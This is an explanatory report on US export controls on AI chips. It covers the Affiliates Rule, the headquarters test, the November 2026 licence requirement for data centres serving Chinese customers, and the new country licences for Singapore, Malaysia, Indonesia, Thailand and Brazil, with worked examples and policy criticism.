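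In June 2026, Kim and a Republican senator, Jim Banks, asked BIS to address the problem. They warned that the gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing (Nellis, 2026, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*). BIS denied there was a gap. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July that a manufacturer supplying a Chinese front company would violate US controls. Warren replied in her letter that he had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the licence requirement meant to catch such sales.

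In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways foundries can overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster explain that the options now depend on where the chip's designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, so these shipments need a licence even if the foundry has not discovered a hidden Chinese parent.

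### The Affiliates Rule and the 50 per cent test

A company is not on the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist, just because it is headquartered in China, and a listed company can own unlisted ones. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, BIS has traditionally treated such companies as "legally distinct" from their listed owner, so restrictions generally apply only to the owner. According to a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, blacklisted firms exploited this by using unlisted subsidiaries and shell companies to obtain American AI chips.

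The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, replaced that approach with an ownership test. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), a company automatically came under Entity List restrictions if one or more listed companies together owned at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) adds that the rule applied to companies outside the United States and also covered affiliates of firms on BIS's Military End User List and certain Treasury sanctions lists. An affiliate faced the strictest licence terms that applied to any of its listed parents.

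Suppose two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30 per cent and 25 per cent of a Malaysian data-centre firm. The Malaysian firm is restricted because together they own 55 per cent, even though neither owns half.

An indirect stake counts in full if the company holding it is itself restricted. Suppose a listed company owns 60 per cent of an unlisted holding company, which owns 30 per cent of the Malaysian firm, and another listed company owns 20 per cent of the firm directly. The holding company is restricted because a listed company owns more than half of it, so its entire stake counts. The total is 30 + 20 = 50 per cent, which is just enough to restrict the Malaysian firm. Multiplying along the chain would instead give the first listed company 0.6 × 30 = 18 per cent, for a total of only 38 per cent. If that company owned 40 per cent of the holding company, the holding company would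 be unrestricted and the total would be below 50 per cent by either method.

The headquarters test can give the opposite answer to the Affiliates Rule. The Malaysian firm with the 30 and 25 per cent shareholders has its headquarters in Malaysia and may have no parent, so it probably does not count as Chinese. A Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted retailer in Hangzhou does count as Chinese, but the Affiliates Rule would not apply to it. The headquarters test concerns advanced chips and products containing them, while Entity List restrictions can also cover equipment that is much more ordinary.

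The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi. In return, China suspended the worldwide export controls on rare earths that it had announced in October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS estimated that suspending the rule would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. That is few for a rule that reached so many companies, but the estimate would not include sales that companies abandoned because they expected BIS to refuse a licence.

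The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect on 9 November, extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice, but China's Commerce Ministry extended its own suspension of export controls by two months on the same day and attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return in January.

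### Five companies with Chinese connections

The table below applies the tests to several companies that place the same hypothetical order. Each orders H200s for a data centre in Malaysia in early November 2026, just before BIS began requiring licences for most buyers there. The last column shows what the Affiliates Rule would mean if it were in force.

| Buyer | Place of incorporation | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
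|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman group run from Beijing | Cayman Islands | Chinese | Restricted if listed companies own half |
| Subsidiary of a Hangzhou company | Singapore | Chinese | Restricted if the parent is listed |
| Data-centre firm spun off from a Chinese parent | Singapore | Depends on who controls it and from where | Restricted if listed companies still own half |
| Local firm with a 20 per cent Chinese shareholder | Malaysia | Probably not Chinese | Unrestricted unless other listed owners bring the total to half |
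| Start-up that moved from China | Singapore | Not Chinese if the headquarters really moved and there is no Chinese parent | Restricted if listed companies own half |

Whether the Cayman group counts as Chinese depends on the meaning of "headquartered", which BIS did not define in its May 2026 guidance. The word ordinarily means the place from which executives run the company, which here is Beijing. If it meant the registered office instead, much of China's internet industry would escape the test. Exporters seem to use the ordinary meaning, since they sought licences to supply Alibaba in Malaysia despite its Cayman parent.

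In the simplest case, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese even if its local managers choose the servers, sign the contracts and run the data centre without consulting anyone in China. The test depends on where the parent is headquartered, regardless of how closely it supervises the subsidiary. For this reason, Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace a customer's ultimate owners.

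A firm spun off from a Chinese parent is harder to classify. A Chinese data-centre company might move its foreign sites into a Singapore company, sell 65 per cent of the shares to international investors and keep 35 per cent. If the new managers work in Singapore and answer to a board that the investors control, the firm has a good case that it is no longer Chinese. The case is much weaker if the old parent kept special shares that let it appoint most of the directors. An exporter would need to see the shareholder agreement as well as the ownership percentages. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, has a similar history.

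A spin-off can also change the buyer's status without changing who uses the chips, because the Singapore firm may keep the Chinese tenants it served before. Until the November 2026 rule, keeping those tenants made no difference under the US restrictions, because they were not buying the chips.

The Chinese shareholder owns only 20 per cent of the Malaysian firm, so it is unlikely to be the parent, and its stake does not make the firm Chinese. But under the November rule, exporters and data centres must now check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. The stake gives them a reason to ask whether the shareholder has more power than 20 per cent suggests, for example through a large loan or a veto over the budget.

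Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The headquarters test depends on where the company and any ultimate parent have their headquarters when the exporter ships the chips, not on the founders' nationality or where they developed the technology. A new address would not be enough if the executives still ran the business from Beijing. If they really moved and Manus has no Chinese parent, it counts as Singaporean under this test.

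The test therefore rewards companies for moving their headquarters out of China. Supporters could argue that the Chinese government finds it harder to direct managers in Singapore. Sceptics could answer that it can still put pressure on founders with relatives, property or engineers in China, which the test does not measure.

In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus, so Manus could also count as American. If Manus is an independent Singaporean company, then since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence to ship H200s to it in Singapore. If Meta is its ultimate parent, the exporter can ship without that licence as long as it meets BIS's reporting requirements. If Manus is still run from China, the exporter needs a licence that BIS presumes it will refuse.

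## The November 2026 licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers

The main requirement of BIS's remote access rule is in section 744.24 of the EAR. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered customers. The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The same rule created the country licences for Singapore and four other countries, removed the control on model weights and reduced the ways foundries can show that an advanced chip is not a controlled data-centre chip.

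BIS argued that this much computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It calls them "super intelligence" models because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

### Which items need a licence, and who must apply

The requirement covers advanced AI chips (classification 3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090). Morrison Foerster notes one exception, high-bandwidth memory, which has its own entry under 3A090. The requirement also covers associated software and technology, and some products listed elsewhere in the regulations, such as encryption equipment with the performance of a controlled chip.

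Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the item must apply for the licence. When the server builder in Taiwan ships machines to the cloud operator in Johor, the builder is reexporting them and so must apply. BIS exempted American-headquartered companies from the new country licences, subject to reporting, but not from section 744.24. The same requirement therefore applies whether an American or a Malaysian cloud company wants to rent a large cluster in Singapore to a Chinese customer.

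The licence requirement can apply to a foreign-made product even if little of it is American. Under the EAR's *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product can fall outside US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, usually 25 per cent or less. According to Morrison Foerster, companies cannot rely on those rules if anyone in the supply chain knows of a use that section 744.24 restricts. For example, a Japanese company might build a complete data-centre module, with generators and cooling, in which American chips account for 20 per cent of the value. It would still need a licence to send the module to a data centre that will serve large Chinese customers.

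### What the supplier has to know

The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how the data centre will use the chips. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. If the Johor operator has announced a contract with a company in Hangzhou, a server builder that ships a thousand H100s without asking about it will struggle to claim it did not know. The server builder has done nothing wrong if the operator finds a Chinese tenant six months after delivery and nobody had planned for one.

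Foreign foundries, like data centres and chip exporters, must check customers for Chinese ownership or control. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) suggests that a data centre's customer list could now matter as much for compliance as the hardware's destination.

Under BIS's May 2025 policy, a supplier needed a licence only if it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Section 744.24 instead bases the requirement on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, so it covers even the tenant in Johor that was building a shopping assistant if the cluster is large enough.

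### Computing power "to or for" a Chinese company

The headquarters test, which includes Macau and the D:5 countries, determines which customers the requirement covers. The D:5 group has more than 20 members, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), so the requirement also covers customers from countries such as Iran and North Korea. As worded, it could also cover a Western company's Chinese subsidiary. For example, a German carmaker's subsidiary with its head office in Shanghai is itself headquartered in China.

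The requirement covers computing power provided "to or for" such a company, whether the access is direct or indirect. "To" covers the ordinary tenant, while "for" appears to cover work that someone else does on a Chinese company's behalf. For example, a Singaporean software studio might rent the chips, train a model on commission and deliver the finished file to a client in Hangzhou that never logs in to the data centre.

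BIS's preamble is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers in one building. It describes access for "an entity" in one place and supplying "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 400 H100s, each has about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have about 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. This fits the reading that all such customers count together, and a cautious operator would count them that way.

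### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

The version of the H100 used in eight-chip servers has the same TPP as the H200, 15,832 before rounding. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000. The table shows how many of each chip it takes to exceed the threshold and includes the older A100 for comparison.

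| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

One way to judge the threshold is to ask how long a cluster of that size would take to perform 10^25 operations. Above this amount of training, European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risks. AI developers often train with 16-bit numbers, and chips in a large cluster achieve perhaps 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The calculation is then:

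1. 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
2. 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second in practice.
3. 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days.

The answer is the same for H100s and B200s because the threshold already adjusts for chip speed. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the time if chip utilisation stayed the same.

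A year is a long wait for a model in a fast-moving field, but useful models can take much less time to train. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's processing speed but have slower connections. A cluster of 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could do that work in about five months.

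Data centres count together towards the threshold if they are "linked", so operators cannot stay below it simply by spreading one cluster over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explain "linked" as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Data centres can be linked digitally as well as physically, so the sites need not be close to each other.

### Data centres that already have their chips

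The licence requirement covers even operators that have no plans to buy anything. If a data centre starts to provide more than the threshold to Chinese-headquartered customers, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, such as one that bought its servers second-hand.

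So if the Johor operator bought a thousand H100s for Malaysian banks in 2025, it must apply to BIS before it rents them all to the Hangzhou company's subsidiary. The operator must consider its suppliers as well as the threat of the Entity List. It needs spare parts and software updates from Nvidia and the server builders, which have their own reasons to write the restriction into their contracts.

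BIS treats existing services differently. A data centre that was providing more than the threshold to Chinese-headquartered customers before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Because BIS wrote "obtain", an operator that applies before the deadline but has no answer by then may have to suspend service to its customer. Chips already on their way to a buyer have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

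An operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is milder than saying the operator will have broken the law, perhaps for a legal reason. If a tenant has used the same chips since 2025, nobody exports anything on 17 February and the use does not change, so it is hard to identify the act that needs a licence. BIS can deny the operator more chips without settling that question.

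### What BIS exempts and how it decides applications

The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products, videos or posts to show each user. BIS gave online retailers and social media companies as examples and said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Section 744.24 therefore does not limit how many chips a Chinese video app can rent to rank videos, but the app would need a licence to train a large chatbot.

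The same chips can run recommendations and train chatbots. An app company might rent a thousand H100s and use 300 for recommendations, leaving 700, or about 11.1 million TPP, for other work. If the exempt share doesn't count, as the wording of the exemption suggests, the company is below the threshold. It could then exceed the threshold by moving another 100 chips to chatbot training overnight. The data centre operator may be unable to tell, since cloud companies often cannot see which programs their customers run.

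BIS will review licence applications case by case. For a Chinese company, that is better than the policy on purchases, under which BIS reserves case-by-case review for users in China and chips of limited power. Pillsbury, a law firm, gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and a B200 exceeds both. A Chinese company that wants B200s therefore faces these policies:

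| How the company gets B200s | BIS's policy |
|---|---|
| Buys them for use in China | Presumption of denial |
| Buys them through a subsidiary in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Rents 334 or more in a foreign data centre | Case by case |
| Rents 333 or fewer in a foreign data centre | No licence under section 744.24, though the supplier may need a country licence |

The policy makes some sense, because BIS can end a rental more easily than it can recover chips that a company owns. But an operator can infer little about its chances from "case by case" review, and a lender may hesitate to finance a cluster whose main tenant needs a licence.

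### Three cases

The Johor operator orders 1,000 H100s in December 2026 for one tenant, a Singapore company with a parent in Hangzhou, and tells the server builder who the tenant is. The tenant plans to train a chatbot. The cluster provides about 15.8 million TPP, so the server builder needs a licence under section 744.24 as well as the new country licence for Malaysia. An order of 700 chips would fall below the section 744.24 threshold and need only the country licence. If the tenant later asked for 100 more from the operator's existing stock, its total would reach 12.7 million TPP and the operator would have to apply for a licence.

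Next, the operator divides the thousand chips equally between Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam, so each site provides about 7.9 million TPP. If the operator's network moves jobs between the sites automatically and keeps copies of the tenant's data at both, the sites are linked and the supplier needs a licence. If the sites have separate networks and merely share an owner, each counts separately, even though one tenant uses both. The case is harder if the operator keeps the sites apart but the tenant connects them with its own software to train one model, because the tenant then runs them as a unified whole and the operator does not. Requiring a licence would better fit the purpose of the linking provision, and an operator that knows about the tenant's plan would be unwise to ship more chips without asking BIS.

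In the last case, a Japanese reseller with no Chinese owners rents the thousand chips in Johor and passes 900 on to the Hangzhou company. The operator's contract names only the reseller. Indirect access counts, and the 14.2 million TPP that reaches the Chinese client is above the threshold, so anyone who supplies the chips knowing this needs a licence. An operator that asks about the reseller's clients and gets convincing but false documents has a good defence, but one that accepts a refusal to answer does not, because the refusal is a warning sign. If the reseller gives the Chinese client only 300 chips and has no other Chinese clients, nobody needs a licence under section 744.24.

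### Were the earlier deployments lawful?

Chinese companies rented large clusters abroad for years before this rule, and operators believed this required no licence. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of those deployments. If BIS considers some of the deployments unlawful, their chip suppliers could face penalties for sales they thought were routine.

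BIS could argue this from a sentence in the preamble, which says that suppliers already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary plainly fits that description. A sale to a Malaysian cloud company that owns the cluster but reserves it for a Chinese tenant fits only if the chips are "for" the tenant. On that reading, suppliers of such clusters have needed licences since November 2023.

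There are good arguments against reading the old rules so broadly. The Wiley alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that export controls did not previously stop data centres from providing remote access to countries where the chips themselves would need a licence. The choice of the word "for" may also matter very little, because BIS's May 2026 guidance used "for entities" in the title and "to entities" in the text, apparently for the same requirement.

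BIS's own May 2025 policy is an even greater obstacle. Its condition about weapons and military intelligence would have had little purpose if suppliers already needed a licence whenever they knew a Chinese company would rent the chips.

BIS has a stronger case where a tenant's own staff controlled the data hall, or where the cloud company existed only to buy chips for one Chinese group. Ordinary rentals appear to have been lawful under the rules at the time.

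The dispute complicates the February deadline, because an operator that wants to keep an existing Chinese customer has to tell BIS what it has been providing and to whom. If BIS thinks the original shipment needed a licence, it could use the application as evidence against the supplier. BIS's May 2026 assurance to data-centre operators does not protect suppliers.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS usually writes its own regulations, but in its press release it described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the US Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

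The Commerce Department did work on the rule. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was completing it. Both accounts can be true if the Treasury and the Council decided the substance and Commerce prepared the text for publication.

BIS did not explain in the press release why it drew attention to the authorship. It may have wanted to show that the rule had support at the top of the government, or to distance itself from decisions it had not made. The rule came out at a politically difficult time, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and Morrison Foerster mention predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress over chips reaching China.

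The rule is legally BIS's, since BIS issued it and will decide the licences. But companies must ask BIS whether their sites are linked or how to count a recommender system, and BIS says it did not write the provisions.

### Criticisms of the threshold and of enforcement

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. CyberScoop reports that Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Comments close on 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licences, so operators will probably have to apply without knowing whether BIS will change the threshold. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites as key subjects for comment.

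The threshold may be too generous. It limits how much computing power a customer has at one time but not how long the customer can keep it. By the earlier calculation, a cluster just below the threshold could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations in three years. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centres, 7,000 in total, without triggering section 744.24. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites for that purpose could make them count as linked. Running finished models for users needs much less communication and is easy to divide among sites.

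The threshold may also be too strict. Forty-two B200 servers are enough to exceed it, and that number will fall as chips improve unless BIS raises the threshold. A Chinese carmaker or drug company could need that many for work with no obvious military value, and BIS exempted only recommender systems, though it can approve such customers case by case. A much lower threshold would have made operators investigate many small customers, while a higher one would have let Chinese developers rent clusters large enough for serious training runs. BIS chose a level at which it thinks customers can train or run advanced models, though the calculations above suggest they can also do so somewhat below it.

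Enforcement is a harder problem, because an inspector can count the servers in a data hall but cannot see who is using them. That information is in contracts and computer logs, which a foreign operator controls. Bureaucracy Times objects that BIS has not shown how much extra licensing will reduce diversion compared with better enforcement of the controls it already had. The objection mainly concerns the five-country licences, but it applies here too, because a company that was willing to lie about the buyer of its chips can also lie about its tenants.

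Supporters answer that enforcement first required a rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". The supporters' point is fair for large, established cloud companies, which had rented openly to Chinese customers because they thought it was legal. Many of them will comply with a clear prohibition even if BIS never inspects them.

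BIS relies on governments to put pressure on less careful operators. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a less favourable status under US export rules. Singapore's digital and trade ministries replied that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They said they were consulting affected companies about the effect on business, but did not promise to check data centres' customers on BIS's behalf.

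## Country licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam and others

The remote access rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. This requirement applies even when there are no Chinese customers. Vietnam is not among the five because BIS already listed it in Country Group D:1, and chip exports to countries in that group have required licences since 2023.

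### How a control by destination works

Under a destination control, an exporter needs a licence to send chips to a listed country, regardless of who owns the buyer or what the buyer plans to do with them, unless an exception applies.

A front company with forged documents may pass both the headquarters test and the data-centre test, because the exporter sees no Chinese parent and no Chinese tenant. If every buyer in Malaysia needs a licence, the exporter has to give BIS the front company's name before shipping the chips, and BIS can check it against intelligence that the exporter does not have. The front company can still lie to BIS, or give an address in a country that is not listed.

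The licence requirement burdens buyers who have done nothing suspicious. A hospital group in Kuala Lumpur that wants sixteen H200s to analyse scans needs a licence, just as a large cloud company does. US rules give the agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant does not count.

The destination can also differ from the address on the invoice. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue, while shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent. If a Singapore company orders H200s for a data centre in Norway, the supplier does not need the Singapore licence. The company would need it if it then moved the servers to Singapore, because that would be a reexport.

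### The 2023 licences for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5

When BIS extended the chip licence requirement to these groups in November 2023, it also extended its controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The chip licence requirement also covered countries on good terms with Washington, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan in D:1 and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in D:4. Israel is also in D:4 but was exempt because it is in A:6, a list of closer US partners.

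BIS meant to let most of this trade continue. For countries in D:1 or D:4 but outside D:5, it presumed approval of licence applications unless the buyer was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The licence requirement let BIS see who was buying and attach conditions.

The lists were poorly suited to controlling AI chips because BIS had not designed them for that purpose. Most members of D:1 are current or former communist states. A supplier therefore needed a licence to send eight H100s to a university in Hanoi, but not to send ten thousand to a Malaysian company in Johor.

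### The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule set a worldwide licence requirement, and BIS sorted countries into three tiers. The first consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan and Norway. Companies headquartered in these countries could receive chips there under a licence exception, with no cap. The third tier consisted of China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, and BIS presumed it would deny licences for them. The middle tier covered every other country, including Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, Switzerland and Poland.

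BIS limited how much computing power could go to countries in the middle tier. Buyers there could obtain chips in several ways, two of which used the "validated end user" programme. Under this programme, BIS approves a company in advance so that its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment.

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | About 1,700 |
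| Individual licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| National validated end user | About 5.1 billion TPP per company in each country by the end of 2027 | About 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 7 per cent of the company's total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | No fixed number |

Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries were eligible for Universal status, which let them build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. Companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries were eligible for National status, which covered only specified locations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Neither status allowed data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

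The caps limited how many AI chips a country could accumulate, which an ordinary country licence does not do. BIS can approve every application from Malaysia on its merits and still find, a few years later, that the country has more AI chips than anyone can monitor. But using a single figure for every country was crude, since it gave Malaysia, which has one of the world's busiest data-centre markets, the same basic allocation as Mauritius.

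Industry and US partners and allies protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement left the older country licences in doubt, because the worldwide requirement had incorporated them along with the headquarters test. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS wrote that it was not enforcing "destination-based license requirements" for advanced chips unless the chips were for Chinese-headquartered companies or others from D:5 countries or Macau. Taken literally, this meant that from May 2025 a Vietnamese company could buy H200s in Hanoi without a licence.

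There are reasons to doubt that BIS meant this. The guidance kept the headquarters test because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and the licence requirement for Vietnam dated from the same time as that test. The literal reading would also have let a supplier send the most powerful chips to an American company's laboratory in Shanghai, which no official has suggested was legal. The government also continued to approve sales to D:4 countries case by case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A cautious exporter would have applied for a licence for Vietnam throughout, but one that did not apply could cite BIS's own wording.

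### The five countries added in November 2026

The November rule ended the doubt about Vietnam by restoring the older country licences. The licences for the five added countries cover transfers within each country as well as shipments to it, so a Malaysian company that sells used H100 servers to another Malaysian company now needs BIS's permission.

A supplier using the exemption for American companies must report the transactions to BIS, reportedly every month. The buyer or its ultimate parent must have its headquarters in the United States, so an independent company registered in Delaware but run from Shenzhen does not qualify. Morrison Foerster describe the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If an American end user is enough, a Malaysian company could receive servers without a licence when it runs them for an American customer. If the buyer itself must be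 American, the Malaysian company needs a licence but an American competitor does not.

The table shows what happens to an order for a hundred H200s that the buyer will use itself. The order totals about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold for data centres with Chinese customers.

| Delivered to | American owner | Local owner | Chinese owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No licence, but the supplier must report | Licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
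| Vietnam | Licence | Licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Japan | No licence | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Norway | No licence | No licence | Licence, presumption of denial |

The rules treat a Chinese owner the same way in every country because the headquarters test applies worldwide. For all other owners, the treatment depends on the country. The oddest result is that an American cloud company faces lighter requirements in Singapore, which BIS considers a diversion risk, than in Vietnam. This is because BIS wrote the exemption only for the five named countries, which include Singapore but not Vietnam, where a licence is needed for older reasons.

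### Vietnam's position

The United States lifted its arms embargo on Vietnam in 2016, so Vietnam is not in Country Group D:5, and a company headquartered in Hanoi is not treated like a Chinese one. A Vietnamese cloud company has difficulty getting the chips, but it can rent its whole cluster to another Vietnamese company without triggering the data-centre test.

From November 2023 a supplier needed a licence to send an H100 to any buyer in Vietnam, including American companies. For some less powerful controlled chips, it could use a licence exception instead. BIS presumed approval for buyers with no Chinese parent, so the requirement mostly delayed purchases rather than preventing them. In April 2024 FPT, a large Vietnamese technology company, announced plans with Nvidia for an AI data centre costing about $200 million, which suggests it did not expect BIS to refuse.

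Vietnam has asked for years to leave Group D:1. Being in the group also complicates its purchases of other advanced technology. After President Trump met Vietnam's leader, To Lam, in February 2026, the Vietnamese government reported that Trump had promised to have the country removed from the restricted groups. Exporters must still follow the D:1 rules until BIS amends the list.

Under the November rule, Vietnam's removal would let Vietnamese companies buy H200s without a country licence, while Malaysian and Singaporean companies would still need one. Washington could avoid this anomaly by naming Vietnam as a sixth country, since the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Vietnam would then have moved from one list to another, although American companies there would gain the exemption.

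Chinese companies use data centres in Vietnam, at least for ordinary purposes. Alibaba was reported in 2024 to be renting server space from two state-owned companies, Viettel and VNPT, and considering a data centre of its own, partly because Vietnamese law requires some companies to store users' data in the country. Storing shopping records takes only ordinary servers, so this is not evidence that Alibaba trained models there on controlled chips. Showing that would require knowing which chips were in the building and what Alibaba ran on them. The 2023 licence requirement should make a cluster of controlled chips in Vietnam easier to trace than one in Johor, because BIS would have an application naming the buyer, though not necessarily the buyer's tenants.

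Vietnam has cheap land and a border with China, so it could attract more of this business if Malaysia becomes harder to use. But a Chinese developer that wants a large cluster there would need a supplier with two licences, one for Vietnam and one for the data centre's Chinese customer, as in Johor.

### Why these five countries, and whether demand will move

BIS's stated reason is the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. The inclusion of the four Southeast Asian countries is easy to explain because they have large or fast-growing data-centre industries, busy ports and close business ties with China. Brazil is far from the region, but TikTok, whose Chinese parent is ByteDance, announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará in December 2025. That may have influenced the choice, although a data centre built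 openly for a Chinese company is a different problem from smuggling.

An earlier draft reportedly named seven countries. The two since dropped may have persuaded US officials that they were low risks, or their governments may have had more influence. The change matters less than it seems because the Secretary can restore a country without rewriting the rule. An unlisted government that sees a surge in chip imports therefore has good reason to investigate before US officials do.

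Whether demand moves will depend on the kind of demand. A Chinese developer that rents openly gains little by going from Johor to Manila. The data-centre licence applies worldwide, so a cluster of a thousand H100s for a Chinese tenant needs that licence in the Philippines too. If the developer moved, the supplier would avoid only the country licence.

A Korean or Australian cloud company has more reason to move. It could serve customers in the region from the Philippines, India or Japan without a licence, as long as it had no large Chinese customers. Johor has advantages that are hard to replace quickly, including power, land and short cables to Singapore, so companies that have already built there will probably apply for licences. New projects are easier to put elsewhere.

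Smugglers can move fastest, because a front company needs only a registration, a bank account and an address where someone can sign for a delivery, and it can set these up in an unlisted country in weeks. The country licences will probably push some diversion into new places instead of ending it. They still have some value, since every move costs money and a new route may attract attention, but BIS will have to keep updating the list.

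American cloud companies may gain most. A Malaysian company in Johor has to wait for BIS approval, while an American company next door can take delivery and report it, so the American company can promise its customers a date. BIS presumably trusts American companies more and can punish them more easily, but host governments that hoped to develop their own cloud industries have reason to resent the difference.

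### What the host countries' own laws cover

BIS can deny chips to a company in Johor or Singapore, but US law gives it no police powers there. To search a warehouse, it needs the host government, which acts under its own laws.

Malaysia has gone furthest in controlling AI chips. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin needs a permit, and that companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods move. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 covering goods not yet on Malaysia's control list. Sending Nvidia servers on to China without a permit is therefore an offence under Malaysian law, regardless of what the sender told its American supplier.

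Malaysia's permit covers only chips that leave or pass through the country. It does not cover servers that stay in Malaysia or stop their owners from renting them to Chinese companies. Malaysia has therefore acted against smuggling without making its data centres give up their Chinese customers.

In February 2025 the Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore enforces export controls agreed multilaterally but has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral ones. Breaking BIS's rules is therefore not in itself an offence in Singapore, but lying to do so often is. Customs law punishes false declarations, and prosecutors have used fraud law against people accused of deceiving server suppliers.

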